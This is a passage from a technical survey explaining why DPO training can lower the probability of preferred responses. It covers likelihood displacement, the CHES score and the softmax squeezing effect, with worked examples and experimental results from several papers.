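Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues gave an early explanation of the fall in the preferred response's probability in *Smaug* (2024), which introduced a modified loss called DPO-Positive. They observed the fall when the edit distance between the two responses was small, meaning that one must insert, delete or replace only a few tokens to turn one into the other.

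A small difference between the responses might seem harmless, since it shows the model exactly what to change. This is true in a simple model where each response is a single token. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues assumed that training changes only the table that turns the hidden embedding h into token scores, and that the model starts with equal probabilities for M possible tokens. The inner product of the two gradients is then −|h|² / M, and each gradient has squared length |h|² (M − 1) / M. The preferred token's log-probability therefore rises at a rate of |h|² and the dispreferred token's falls at the same rate, whatever M is.

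This result depends on the fixed hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred response never loses probability in this kind of model, so the drops they saw with single-token responses depend on changes to the hidden embedding.

Longer responses add a problem even when the embeddings don't change. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues used the same assumptions as Pal and colleagues to analyze, token by token, two responses that are identical except for one token in the middle.

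Both responses have the same tokens in the same context before the token where they differ, so the push up and the push down cancel there.

At the token where the two responses differ, the log probability of the preferred token rises at a rate of 1 − p + q, where p is the probability of the preferred token and q is that of the dispreferred one. If the two tokens are equally likely, the rate is 1.

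After the differing token, the two responses contain the same tokens, but in slightly different contexts. DPO raises each of these tokens in one context and lowers it in the other. The calculation treats the scores at each position as common to both contexts, so the token's score moves in the direction of the stronger push in both. Pal and colleagues assumed that the model gives each later token a higher probability when it follows the preferred version. The token's gradient is then larger on the dispreferred side, so its score falls in both contexts.

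For example, suppose only two tokens are possible at a later position, and the correct one has probability 0.9 after the preferred version and 0.5 after the dispreferred one. The log probability of that token in the preferred response changes at a rate of 2 × 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.08. Thirteen such tokens outweigh the gain of 1 at the token where the responses differ, so the whole preferred response becomes less likely even though the model has learned the correct choice at that token.

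This result depends on the assumption about confidence. If the probabilities were reversed, with 0.5 after the preferred version and 0.9 after the dispreferred one, the same token would gain at a rate of 0.4. Text after a mistake is plausibly harder to predict, but the dispreferred answer need not be harder to predict when the two answers differ in style or tone.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested these predictions by fine-tuning GPT-2 small and then training it with DPO to label tweets as positive or negative. The preferred response had the correct label and the dispreferred response had the wrong one. In one version of the data, each response was only the one-word label. In others, the word "sentiment" or the phrase "sentiment based on my judgement" followed the label.

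The preferred response became more likely only in the single-word version. Its probability fell when "sentiment" followed the label, and fell further with the longer phrase. The cosine between the two responses' gradients was negative for single words and rose with the length of the shared ending. In another version, shared text appeared on both sides of the label. There, the gradients of the words "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some identical tokens had a cosine close to 1.

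In the versions with a shared ending, however, the preferred response became less likely even though the gradients did not meet DPO's condition for a fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the small-step approximation is too loose. The data may also have contributed, because "Positive sentiment" is the preferred response to a cheerful tweet and the dispreferred response to a gloomy one, so training on one tweet counteracts training on the other. The experiment therefore supports the predicted order of the cases better than the exact threshold.

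The two responses in a real preference pair rarely differ by only one token, but they still share many words. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that just 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens in the HH data and 85.9% of the overlap within pairs. When they left very frequent tokens out of the gradient calculation, the average cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients fell at every checkpoint they measured.

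These tokens also contain little information about which response is better. A reward model given only the frequent tokens matched the human labels 51.7% of the time, which is about chance. It matched them 61.4% of the time when given only the remaining tokens and 67.8% when given the full responses. Leaving frequent tokens out of the loss therefore removes some of the interference while losing a modest amount of information, but a lower cosine does not by itself guarantee that the preferred response will become more likely.

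*GAW-PO* (2026) uses gradients instead of frequency to choose which tokens to protect. It compares the gradient of each dispreferred token with that of the paired preferred response and with the average gradient of all preferred responses, and protects the token if its gradient aligns with either. The comparison with the average accounts for interference between pairs, which a comparison within one pair would miss.

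### Why edit distance does not predict the fall

If shared tokens cause the interference, the preferred response's probability should fall most in pairs with a small edit distance. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They ranked the pairs by edit distance, adjusted for length, and selected groups of 512 pairs at five points between the least and the most similar. They then trained models separately on each group with DPO and measured the change in the preferred responses' average log probability.

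Edit distance did not predict the change in the preferred responses' likelihood, which rose in almost every group and fell only slightly in the rest. Razin and colleagues found similar results with another data set, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO instead of DPO. They accept that a small edit distance can cause displacement in controlled settings like those Pal and colleagues used, but it is a poor predictor of displacement in ordinary preference data.

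The algebra helps to explain this. Suppose the two responses begin with the same text, and let a be the gradient from that shared text. Then s_w = a + b_w and s_l = a + b_l, where b_w and b_l come from the parts that differ. Under DPO the preferred response falls when s_w · s_l − |s_w|² is positive, and this difference equals

(a + b_w) · (b_l − b_w)

Shared text adds |a|² to both the inner product and |s_w|², so these terms cancel. The shared text's remaining effect is a · (b_l − b_w), which can be positive or negative.

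In the simple model with a fixed hidden embedding, when the responses differ only in their last token, the probability of the preferred response falls if a · (b_l − b_w) is greater than |h|², and the probability of the dispreferred response rises if the same quantity is less than −|h|². A longer shared beginning tends to increase the magnitude of this quantity, making both probabilities more likely to move in the same direction, but its length does not determine whether they rise or fall.

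Edit distance also counts replacing a word with its synonym the same as replacing it with its opposite, although the model may represent the results very differently. On the same data, Razin and colleagues' CHES score, which compares the responses using the model's hidden embeddings, ranked the groups in exactly the same order as their falls in probability.

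## How probability can move to an answer with the opposite meaning

Shared wording cannot be the whole cause of displacement, because Razin and colleagues also produced it by training on a single prompt with one-word responses. No other pairs can interfere in that setting, and an 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to learn one comparison. In some runs, the probability that the preferred token lost went to a token with the opposite meaning.

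### Training on a single word

The prompts came from the Persona data set, where each prompt asks a model whether it would make a given statement. Razin and colleagues used the 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means. In one example, the statement is that important goals sometimes require doing bad things.

They first ran one pass of SFT on all the prompts. If a statement agreed that the ends justify the means, they labeled it with a random choice from No, Never, Maybe and Perhaps. If it disagreed, they labeled it Yes, Yeah, Sure, Certainly or Absolutely. They then trained the model with DPO for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt, with β = 0.1. They did this ten times for each model and pair, using different prompts. To rule out unstable training as an explanation for the results, they kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout, which left at least five in every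 case.

Three of the six cases are shown here, with probabilities averaged over runs:

| Model | Training pair | Largest fall of the preferred token | Gaining tokens with the same meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No | Yes, yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes, yes | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure, sure | Maybe, No, Never |

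A word can appear both as the preferred token and among the gaining tokens because models have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and for its capitalized and lowercase forms.

The average fall in the preferred response's probability ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 across the six cases. Training the models to prefer Yes over No moved probability to other spellings of Yes in all three models. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the two responses were similar, as No and Never are.

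The preferred token's probability also fell in models that had not been through SFT, by 0.10 to 0.99. In these models, however, only one of the three pairs with similar meanings, No over Never in Gemma-2B, moved probability to words with a different meaning. With IPO instead of DPO, all three pairs did, although the preferred token's probability often fell only slightly, with drops ranging from 0.01 to 0.87.

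Each of these figures is the largest drop between any two training steps, and the preferred token's probability often rose first. In four of the six main cases, the preferred token was more probable on average after 100 steps than before the first. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer No over Never, the largest drop in No's probability was 0.21, yet it finished 0.84 above where it started. If likelihood displacement means a fall between the start and end of training, these four cases do not show it on average.

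The rise of Yes in OLMo-1B was also brief. After five steps of training the model to prefer No over Never, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average, and this was among the three largest increases in all eight stable runs. By step 25, Yes was no longer in the top three, and nearly all the gain was in "no" and "No" with a space in front, which had risen by 0.90 and 0.09. The same sequence took longer with IPO. Yes was up by 0.50 at step 25, and "no" with a space in front was up by 0.94 at step 100.

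So the same training run was catastrophic after 5 steps and mostly benign after 25. It is unclear which stage better represents ordinary training, where the model sees each pair only a few times but takes many steps on other pairs.

### Why Yes can gain from a comparison of No and Never

The model scores a possible next token z by taking the inner product W_z · h. Here h is the hidden embedding, which is different for each prompt and position, and W_z is the token unembedding, z's row in a table that all prompts and positions share.

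Write W₊ for the row of the preferred token and W₋ for the row of the dispreferred one. A token's log probability is its score minus a normalising term. This term is the same for both tokens, so it cancels from the difference between their log probabilities, which is (W₊ − W₋) · h. A DPO step increases this difference in two ways:

- It moves the hidden embedding h in the direction W₊ − W₋.
- It moves the row W₊ in the direction of h and the row W₋ in the opposite direction.

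Moving the two rows never makes the preferred token less likely, so displacement cannot occur in the simple model, where the hidden embedding h is fixed. Moving h is riskier because it changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. A token's score rises if its row points in the direction W₊ − W₋, even if the token was not in the training pair.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can favour the opposite answer. Never is at −2 on a line, No is at −1 and Yes is at +1, and training moves only the hidden embedding. If No is preferred to Never, training moves the embedding in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1, which is away from Never but also towards Yes.

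A step of one unit adds each token's position to its score, which multiplies its probability by e^position before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The starting probabilities below are arbitrary. (They would come from other dimensions, which stay fixed.)

| Token | Position | Probability before | Before rescaling | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.60 | 0.221 | 0.41 |
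| Never | −2 | 0.30 | 0.041 | 0.08 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.272 | 0.51 |

No was twice as likely as Never before the step and is more than five times as likely after it. At β = 1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. But Yes, which wasn't in the training pair, is now the most likely answer.

As in the experiments, the probability of No rises slightly at first. It goes from 0.600 to 0.604 during roughly the first seventh of the step, because Never loses more probability than Yes gains. After that, Yes gains more than Never loses, so No falls.

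If training prefers Yes over No, the training direction is 1 − (−1) = +2. Yes is the furthest token in that direction, so it gains the most probability. This agrees with the experiments, in which training on the pair with opposite meanings mostly moved probability to other spellings of the preferred word.

### The three theorems

Razin and colleagues proved general versions of these effects by treating every hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can move directly. In a real network, the same weights produce the embeddings for all texts, so changing one embedding usually changes others. They also assumed very small training steps, so the theorems give the direction of change at one moment, not the result of a whole run.

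The first theorem is about when a single preferred token loses probability. Its log probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, as this quantity grows:

W₊ · W₋ + sum over other tokens z of p(z | x) · [W_z · (W₊ − W₋)]

The product W₊ · W₋ is large when the two tokens have similar rows. The sum is large when other likely tokens lie in the direction the hidden embedding moves. In the one-dimensional example, the product is (−1) × (−2) = 2, and the sum is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. As Yes becomes more likely, the sum grows, which adds to the downward pressure on No.

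The second theorem is about which other tokens gain. The log probability of a token z outside the pair changes at a rate proportional to

W_z · (W₊ − W₋) + c

where c is the same for all such tokens. At any moment, the token whose row has the largest inner product with W₊ − W₋ therefore has the fastest-growing log probability.

This lets tokens unlike the preferred one gain. The vector W₊ − W₋ has one part along W₊ and another perpendicular to it. Razin and colleagues found that the perpendicular part was longer in all six main cases they measured. When No was preferred over Never in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the part along No had length 0.16. Directions in the table tend to correspond to aspects of meaning, so a token can gain from the difference between No and Never without resembling No.

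However, the lengths alone do not show that Yes lies in that direction, because two unrelated rows of equal length would also give two parts of equal length. The measurements are consistent with a shift to Yes, and the training runs are the evidence that it sometimes happens.

The third theorem extends the analysis to longer responses. The single-token effect still applies at the first position where the responses differ, but there is a further effect. The preferred response's log probability falls faster as this quantity grows:

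sum over i, j of a_ij (h₊ᵢ · h₋ⱼ) − sum over i, j of b_ij (h₊ᵢ · h₊ⱼ)

Here h₊ᵢ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token i of the preferred response, and h₋ⱼ is the corresponding embedding for token j of the dispreferred response. The coefficients a_ij and b_ij lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's prediction errors at the two positions, meaning the differences between the probabilities it predicted and the actual token.

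This effect comes from changes to the shared table, unlike the single-token effect. When training lowers a token's score in the dispreferred response, it changes that token's row, which the preferred response also uses. The change affects the preferred response more if the hidden embeddings at the two positions are similar. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyze a special case, in which the two responses differ in one token.

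Training on several prompts can also move probability to an answer with the opposite meaning. Suppose No is preferred to Never on one prompt, and Yes is preferred to Sure on another. If the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, training on the second raises the score of Yes on the first. This makes No less likely on the first prompt if Yes is already more likely than Sure. In the Persona data, the embeddings of any two prompts had a positive inner product in all three models, so this kind of transfer is realistic.

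### The CHES score

The third theorem is awkward to use on a data set because every pair of positions has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues simplified it by setting all the coefficients to one. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|²

H₊ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and H₋ is the corresponding sum for the dispreferred response. The inner product H₊ · H₋ measures how similar the two sums are, taking their lengths into account. The score is positive when H₊ · H₋ is larger than |H₊|², the inner product of H₊ with itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

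The formula has the same form as the general condition for a fall under DPO, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. It takes much less compute, since a developer only needs to run the model once over the data. The score depends on the model, so the same pair may cause trouble for one model but not another.

Setting every coefficient to one is crude because it ignores their signs and sizes. Across the models and data sets that Razin and colleagues examined, just over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, so up to 31% get the wrong sign. If the model predicts a token almost with certainty, its prediction error is close to zero and so are the true coefficients, but CHES gives that position full weight.

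The score nevertheless worked well in tests. On UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues ran the same test as for edit distance, with groups of 512 pairs around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the CHES score. They trained for one pass through each group, only 16 steps at a batch size of 32, and averaged the results over three runs.

In every model tested on UltraFeedback, ranking the five groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the probability of their preferred responses fell. These responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups and much less likely in the highest-scoring ones. The probability of five groups matching the predicted order by chance is 1 in 120. Tests on AlpacaFarm, with IPO and with OLMo-1B gave similar results.

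Razin and colleagues also tried another simpler measure, the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, which is a natural choice because the last embedding depends on the whole response. It failed in the same way as edit distance, probably because the pairs responsible for displacement were spread across the groups.

### How much of the score is length?

Response length strongly affects CHES. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each additional token tends to make the summed embedding vectors longer.

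Suppose, as an extreme case, that every hidden embedding is the same unit vector. If the preferred response has m tokens and the dispreferred one has n, the score is m × (n − m). A preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 200 give a score of 10,000. Swapping the lengths gives −20,000, although the embeddings contain nothing that distinguishes the responses.

The same tendency appears in real data. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Llama 3 8B came from an arithmetic problem about the price of two birdhouses. The preferred solution had 210 tokens and the dispreferred one had 425. One of the lowest-scoring pairs was for a request for a crab bisque recipe. The preferred response had 508 tokens, while the dispreferred one had 16 and consisted of a title and a confidence rating.

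Some of the score's success may therefore come from length alone. A longer dispreferred response tends to have a larger gradient, which by itself makes the preferred response's probability more likely to fall. Razin and colleagues did not compare CHES with the difference in length, so their test cannot show how much of the score's success is due to length.

The paper also defines a length-normalized score, which uses the average hidden embedding of each response instead of the sum. In the extreme case above, this score is zero regardless of the responses' lengths. It is safer for selecting data, because removing pairs with high raw scores would mostly leave pairs whose preferred response is longer, and training on them could teach the model to write longer answers. The paper uses the normalized score to filter refusal data.

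### Extensions and objections

Later work has applied the same analysis to reinforcement learning. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and training raises the probability of the better ones and lowers that of the worse ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows that correct answers can lose probability or barely gain any. It calls this "lazy likelihood displacement" and defines it as a change in the correct answer's log probability below a small threshold ε, which may be zero.

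*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use tools, where a single attempt can contain several actions with the tools' output in between. According to the paper, the effect is worse when correct and incorrect responses have similar embeddings, as in CHES, and when the incorrect response has a low probability, which means large prediction errors and therefore large coefficients. CHES sets every coefficient to one, so it may underestimate the harm from incorrect responses that the model was already unlikely to write.

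Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, accept the CHES results but object that filtering out similar pairs discards comparisons that may still be useful. They tried a simpler filter, which removed pairs whose two responses had log probabilities that differed by no more than 3 under the reference model. They then measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

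| Training | Mistral 7B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.7% | 32.6% |
| DPO without the close pairs | 9.4% | 32.9% |
| The same, then their method on the close pairs | 11.7% | 35.8% |

Removing the close pairs made little difference, but using them in another way helped. This method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks which ones make the preferred responses more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely, and uses the results to choose the direction of the update.

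This is evidence that close pairs contain useful information, but it does not test CHES, because two responses can have nearly the same probability and still have very different hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES improves general instruction following.

### Which longer responses gain

CHES predicts how far the preferred response's probability will fall, but not where that probability will go. The second theorem predicts this for single tokens. Razin and colleagues derived a similar formula for longer responses, in which the change in a response's probability depends on how its hidden embeddings align with those of y+ and y−. But the formula's coefficients can be positive or negative, and the researchers could not establish which sign is typical. A response that begins like the preferred one generally gets an extra upward push, and one that begins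 like the dispreferred one gets a downward push. Beyond that, the theory cannot predict whether displacement will be benign or catastrophic.

An experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* provides partial evidence for longer text. After one training step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Responses similar in meaning also became more likely, while unrelated ones hardly changed. The paper calls this "semantic spillover" and suggests that it can contribute to displacement. The effect is milder than the shift from No to Yes, since the preferred response itself became more likely here.

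*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) instead emphasises how likely a response was before DPO. It finds that DPO can shift probability to responses outside the preference pair, particularly those that were already likely. In its experiment, a third response that had a high probability after SFT gained probability during DPO, even though the preferred response also became more likely.

This is compatible with the second theorem, which is about log probabilities and therefore about the factor by which a token's probability changes. In the one-dimensional example, the step multiplies the probability of any token at +1 by about 5.1. Yes rises from 0.10 to 0.51, but a rare token at the same position would rise only from 0.0001 to about 0.0005.

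## How pushing down an unlikely response feeds the model's favourite one

An output can also gain probability simply because it was already the most likely one. When training pushes down an unlikely output, the most likely output gains probability and most of the others lose it, including good ones. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) named this the squeezing effect and derived it from the softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities.

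### One step against one token

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all tokens. A token therefore becomes less likely if its own score falls or if the total grows. A gradient step against token y does both:

- The score of y changes by −η(1 − p_y).
- The score of every other token i changes by +η p_i.

Here p is a token's probability before the step and η is the step size. The hidden embedding stays fixed, as in the simple model of the earlier sections. The most likely tokens get the largest increases because they contribute most to the total, so raising their scores increases it most.

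Suppose a model has four ways to complete "My favourite fruit is", and training takes one step, with η = 1, to push down either the least likely or the most likely one.

| Token | Before | After a push against durian | After a push against apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| banana | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| cherry | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| durian | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down durian raises banana's score by 0.20 but apple's by 0.70, so banana's probability falls after rescaling. Apple's probability rises by 0.10. Durian's probability was already close to zero, so more than nine tenths of that gain comes from banana and cherry, which the training step did not target. By contrast, pushing down apple raises the probability of all three other tokens.

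When a small step pushes down token y, another token i gains probability if p_i + p_y is greater than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which is 0.54 here. Only apple gains when y is durian, but every other token gains when y is apple, because apple's probability of 0.70 is already greater than 0.54.

Ren and Sutherland proved that, whatever the starting probabilities, the token being pushed down always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on how concentrated the probabilities are. They share the gain equally if all tokens start out equally likely, but they all lose probability if the most likely token already has nearly all of it.

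They also report that when the target is rarer, bystanders lose more probability and the favourite gains more. The fruit example matches the first trend but not the second. Pushing down banana would leave cherry with slightly more probability than pushing down durian does, but it would also raise apple higher, to 0.88, because banana has more probability to lose.

In a simulation with 50 classes, Ren and Sutherland gave the model high confidence in classes 5 to 11, with class 11 the highest. Pushing down class 11 moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and hardly changed the others. A push of the same size against class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, made class 11 much more likely and every other class less likely, including 6, 9 and 10. Mouiche and Bahi reproduced the effect in a similar model that doesn't involve language, and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes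 the same pattern in reinforcement learning.

### Why off-policy responses are the dangerous case

Off-policy dispreferred responses come from people or other models, so they often contain tokens that the model in training would rarely choose. Pushing them down resembles the push against durian. (What counts is the probability of each token after the text before it, not that of the whole response.)

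On-policy responses are safer because they contain mostly likely tokens. More precisely, if training pushes down tokens drawn at random from the model, the score changes average to zero. Each push against another token raises apple's score by 0.70, and each push against apple lowers it by 0.30. Apple is drawn 70% of the time, so these changes cancel out on average. The same holds for every token. Real dispreferred responses are not random draws, because a rater has judged them worse, but pushing them down no longer systematically shifts probability towards the favourite. That shift can return if the model changes during training while the responses stay the same.

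DPO gives each pair less weight as its margin grows. But the margin measures change from the reference model, so a dispreferred response that was extremely unlikely from the start gets the same initial weight as a common one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that the weight also shrinks too little later on. When σ(margin) has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, the weight is still 40% of its initial value.

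Their remedy multiplies the dispreferred response's term in the loss by a second weight, which approaches zero when the average log probability of the response's tokens is very low. They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which reads both images and text. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, the model scored 71.8 after SFT, 71.1 after DPO and 74.6 with their method, which also changes the SFT stage. According to their ablations, the second weight accounts for most of the improvement. Mouiche and Bahi's method similarly shrinks the gradient when the target's probability is extremely low.

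### When the two pushes cancel

The calculation so far covers only half of DPO, which also pushes the preferred response up. Suppose banana is preferred to durian, and both follow the same prompt. Pushing banana up subtracts the amounts that pushing durian down added, 0.70 for apple, 0.09 for cherry and so on. With equal weights these amounts cancel, leaving a change of +1 in banana's score and −1 in durian's.

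Banana, the preferred token, then rises from 0.20 to 0.41 and apple falls from 0.70 to 0.52, so there is no squeezing. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred token must gain when the hidden embedding is fixed. Ren and Sutherland accept this limit in an appendix but argue that squeezing still dominates when the two contexts are dissimilar.

Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, develops this argument further. Suppose the preferred response begins "I think" and the dispreferred one begins "I don't believe". Training pushes "think" up and "don't" down after the same text, "I", so the softmax terms of the two pushes cancel. It then pushes "believe" down after "I don't", where the preferred response has no token to push up. From there on, each push against the dispreferred response can squeeze probability towards whichever token is already most likely at that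 point.

This can affect the preferred response because the model cannot set the scores in each context independently. All contexts share one table of token rows, so a push in one context also changes the scores in others. Where the hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, as almost all did for Llama 3 8B, the same favourites also gain in those other contexts.

One such push has a small effect, but a data set contains many. If banana is the preferred token in the fruit example, a small upward push raises its log probability at a rate of 1.14. A push against durian in another context, with the same probabilities and a tenth of the influence, lowers banana's log probability at a rate of 0.033, so thirty-five of these pushes outweigh the direct one.

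That sum leaves out the upward pushes on the preferred responses to other prompts, which also affect other contexts and lower the favourite's score. If each of the thirty-five contexts also had an upward push on cherry, about three quarters of banana's loss would disappear. So squeezing can accumulate only if the upward pushes fail to undo it. Ren's explanation is that upward pushes raise many different tokens and so spread probability out, while downward pushes keep moving it to the same few favourites.

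He tested this in a small model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, which predicts each token from the one before it. The preferred and dispreferred sequences were equally long and random, so there was no preference to learn. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter. Adding equally strong pushes against the dispreferred sequences made them clearly more peaked, although the favourite token sometimes changed during training. This shows that paired pushes need not cancel over a whole sequence, but we can't infer from a model this small how much squeezing remains in a large one.

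### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic's HH data or UltraFeedback, and followed 500 of the prompts in detail.

For each of these prompts they measured the log probabilities of up to 14 kinds of response. Besides the preferred and dispreferred responses, these included rewordings that kept the meaning, rewordings that kept the format but changed the meaning, answers to other questions, an unrelated English sentence and scrambled words. The usual two curves track only the preferred and dispreferred responses, so they can't show whether a fall in both just means that their paraphrases gained.

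Nearly every tracked response, including the paraphrases, lost probability under DPO, though the preferred response often rose at first. Directly pushing the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down still affected how fast the probabilities fell. The dispreferred response fell faster than its paraphrases, while the preferred response fell more slowly than its own. Paraphrases of the preferred response also fell more slowly than those of the dispreferred one.

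To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland looked at each position in a preferred response and took the token with the highest probability under the model, given the preferred text before it. They then added up the log probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT raised the log probability of the preferred responses themselves from about −130 to −90.

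This sequence is called the greedy response, but it isn't text that the model would write. Each token is the model's top choice to follow the preferred response's words up to that point, not its own earlier choices, so the sequence may not be grammatical. The figure measures how strongly the model favours its top choice at each step. A preferred response gains probability wherever it uses that top choice and tends to lose it elsewhere, so its total probability can fall while the model becomes more confident.

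Further results fit a general squeeze better than an effect confined to each pair. In the thesis, the same measure rose even when the preceding text was random words. When Ren and Sutherland ran SFT for zero, one or ten passes before DPO, probabilities fell faster during DPO after longer SFT. Longer SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked and the dispreferred responses less likely, and both should strengthen squeezing. With the same learning rate in both stages, even scrambled words lost probability much faster during DPO than during SFT.

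Movement of the hidden embeddings can also concentrate probability on a few tokens, so this may not be the only mechanism. Ren and Sutherland say that most of their conclusions agree with those of Razin and colleagues, but that the two accounts of squeezing still need to be reconciled.

A model with very peaked predictions may also get stuck in repetition. Ren gives the example of a DPO-trained model that repeatedly thanks the user for "using me". He suggests that squeezing makes such loops more common because it raises the probability of words and phrases that were already frequent.

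### Fine-tuning on the dispreferred responses first

One way to avoid the harm from pushing down unlikely responses is to make them likely first. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both responses in each pair, then ordinary DPO. The first stage teaches the model to write answers that the second must suppress. But in general-purpose data the dispreferred answer is often reasonable and only somewhat worse, and DPO can easily push down a response once the model is likely to produce it.

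The method was tested on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 pairs from the HH data. In SFT, one version of the model was trained on only the preferred responses, and the other was also trained on the dispreferred ones. Both versions had two passes of SFT and then identical DPO training. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared their answers to about 1,000 test questions. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the version that was also trained on the dispreferred responses.

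| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra SFT did slight harm at first, as expected, but helped after DPO. After two passes, one judge finds a large advantage and the other almost none. Both rate four passes above two or six.

The probabilities moved as the theory predicts. In the modified version, the other tracked responses lost probability more slowly. The total probability of the model's top choices dropped when DPO began, because some of those choices now belonged to the dispreferred response. This total also finished lower than in the ordinary version.

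Even so, the win rates do not isolate the effect of squeezing, because the modified version saw twice as many examples in each pass of SFT. The comparisons also left out degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, which squeezing is supposed to encourage. Ren reports that both versions produced such answers, but the modified version produced fewer.

The method is a poor fit when dispreferred responses are dangerous or abusive, because SFT would teach the model to produce them and DPO might not fully undo that. Ren suggests either fine-tuning on a varied set of acceptable answers instead, which would flatten the model's predictions, or first removing the sensitive parts of the dispreferred responses.

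### Squeezing as a matter of curvature

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same softmax step in terms of curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the scores move in a given direction. The paper treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one thing. Keeping them apart is clearer, because displacement is the fall in the preferred response's probability and squeezing is one possible cause.

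Their analysis follows the residual, the list of differences between the model's probabilities and the target, which is 1 for the token in question and 0 for all others. Along a direction with curvature λ, one small step multiplies the residual by

1 − ηλ

η is positive for an upward push, so the residual shrinks, and negative for a downward push, so the residual grows. In both cases, the residual changes fastest where the curvature is highest.

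In the fruit example, the direction of highest curvature has λ = 0.33. Moving along it raises apple by 1 and lowers banana by 0.79, cherry by 0.19 and durian by 0.02. Almost all of this change is among the model's most likely tokens, so much of the effect of pushing down durian falls on apple and banana.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an existing training method that takes curvature into account. Before each step, it moves the parameters a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original parameters and applies that gradient. The factor above becomes

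1 − η(λ + rλ²)

where r is proportional to ρ. If r has the same sign as η, the added term speeds up the shrinking in an upward push and slows the growth in a downward one. With η = −1 and λ = 0.33, the residual grows by 33% without SAM and by 22% with r = −1. In the usual DPO code, which gives the dispreferred response a negative term in the loss instead of a negative learning rate, a positive ρ has the right effect on both responses.

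Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the training time because it needs a second pass through the network. Luo and colleagues use a variant called logits-SAM, which applies the shift only to the table that produces the token scores and adds 2 to 3% to the training time. When they tracked GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B during training, SAM raised the probability of the preferred responses, slowed the fall in probability of the dispreferred ones, and kept the model's most confident responses from becoming more likely.

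They also measured Pythia-2.8B's win rates at several values of ρ against the model after SFT and against the preferred responses in the data, with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

| Task and opponent | DPO | ρ = 0.00001 | ρ = 0.0001 | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, SFT model | 70.5% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 65.5% |
| Dialogue, preferred responses | 56.4% | 58.3% | 60.5% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
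| Summaries, SFT model | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 84.3% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, preferred responses | 34.8% | 34.0% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 29.3% |

Only ρ = 0.0001 improves on DPO in all four rows, and the largest value is worse than DPO in all four. For Mistral 7B, with ρ tuned, the method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 19.0% to 23.1%. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose less, from 13.1% to 13.9%.

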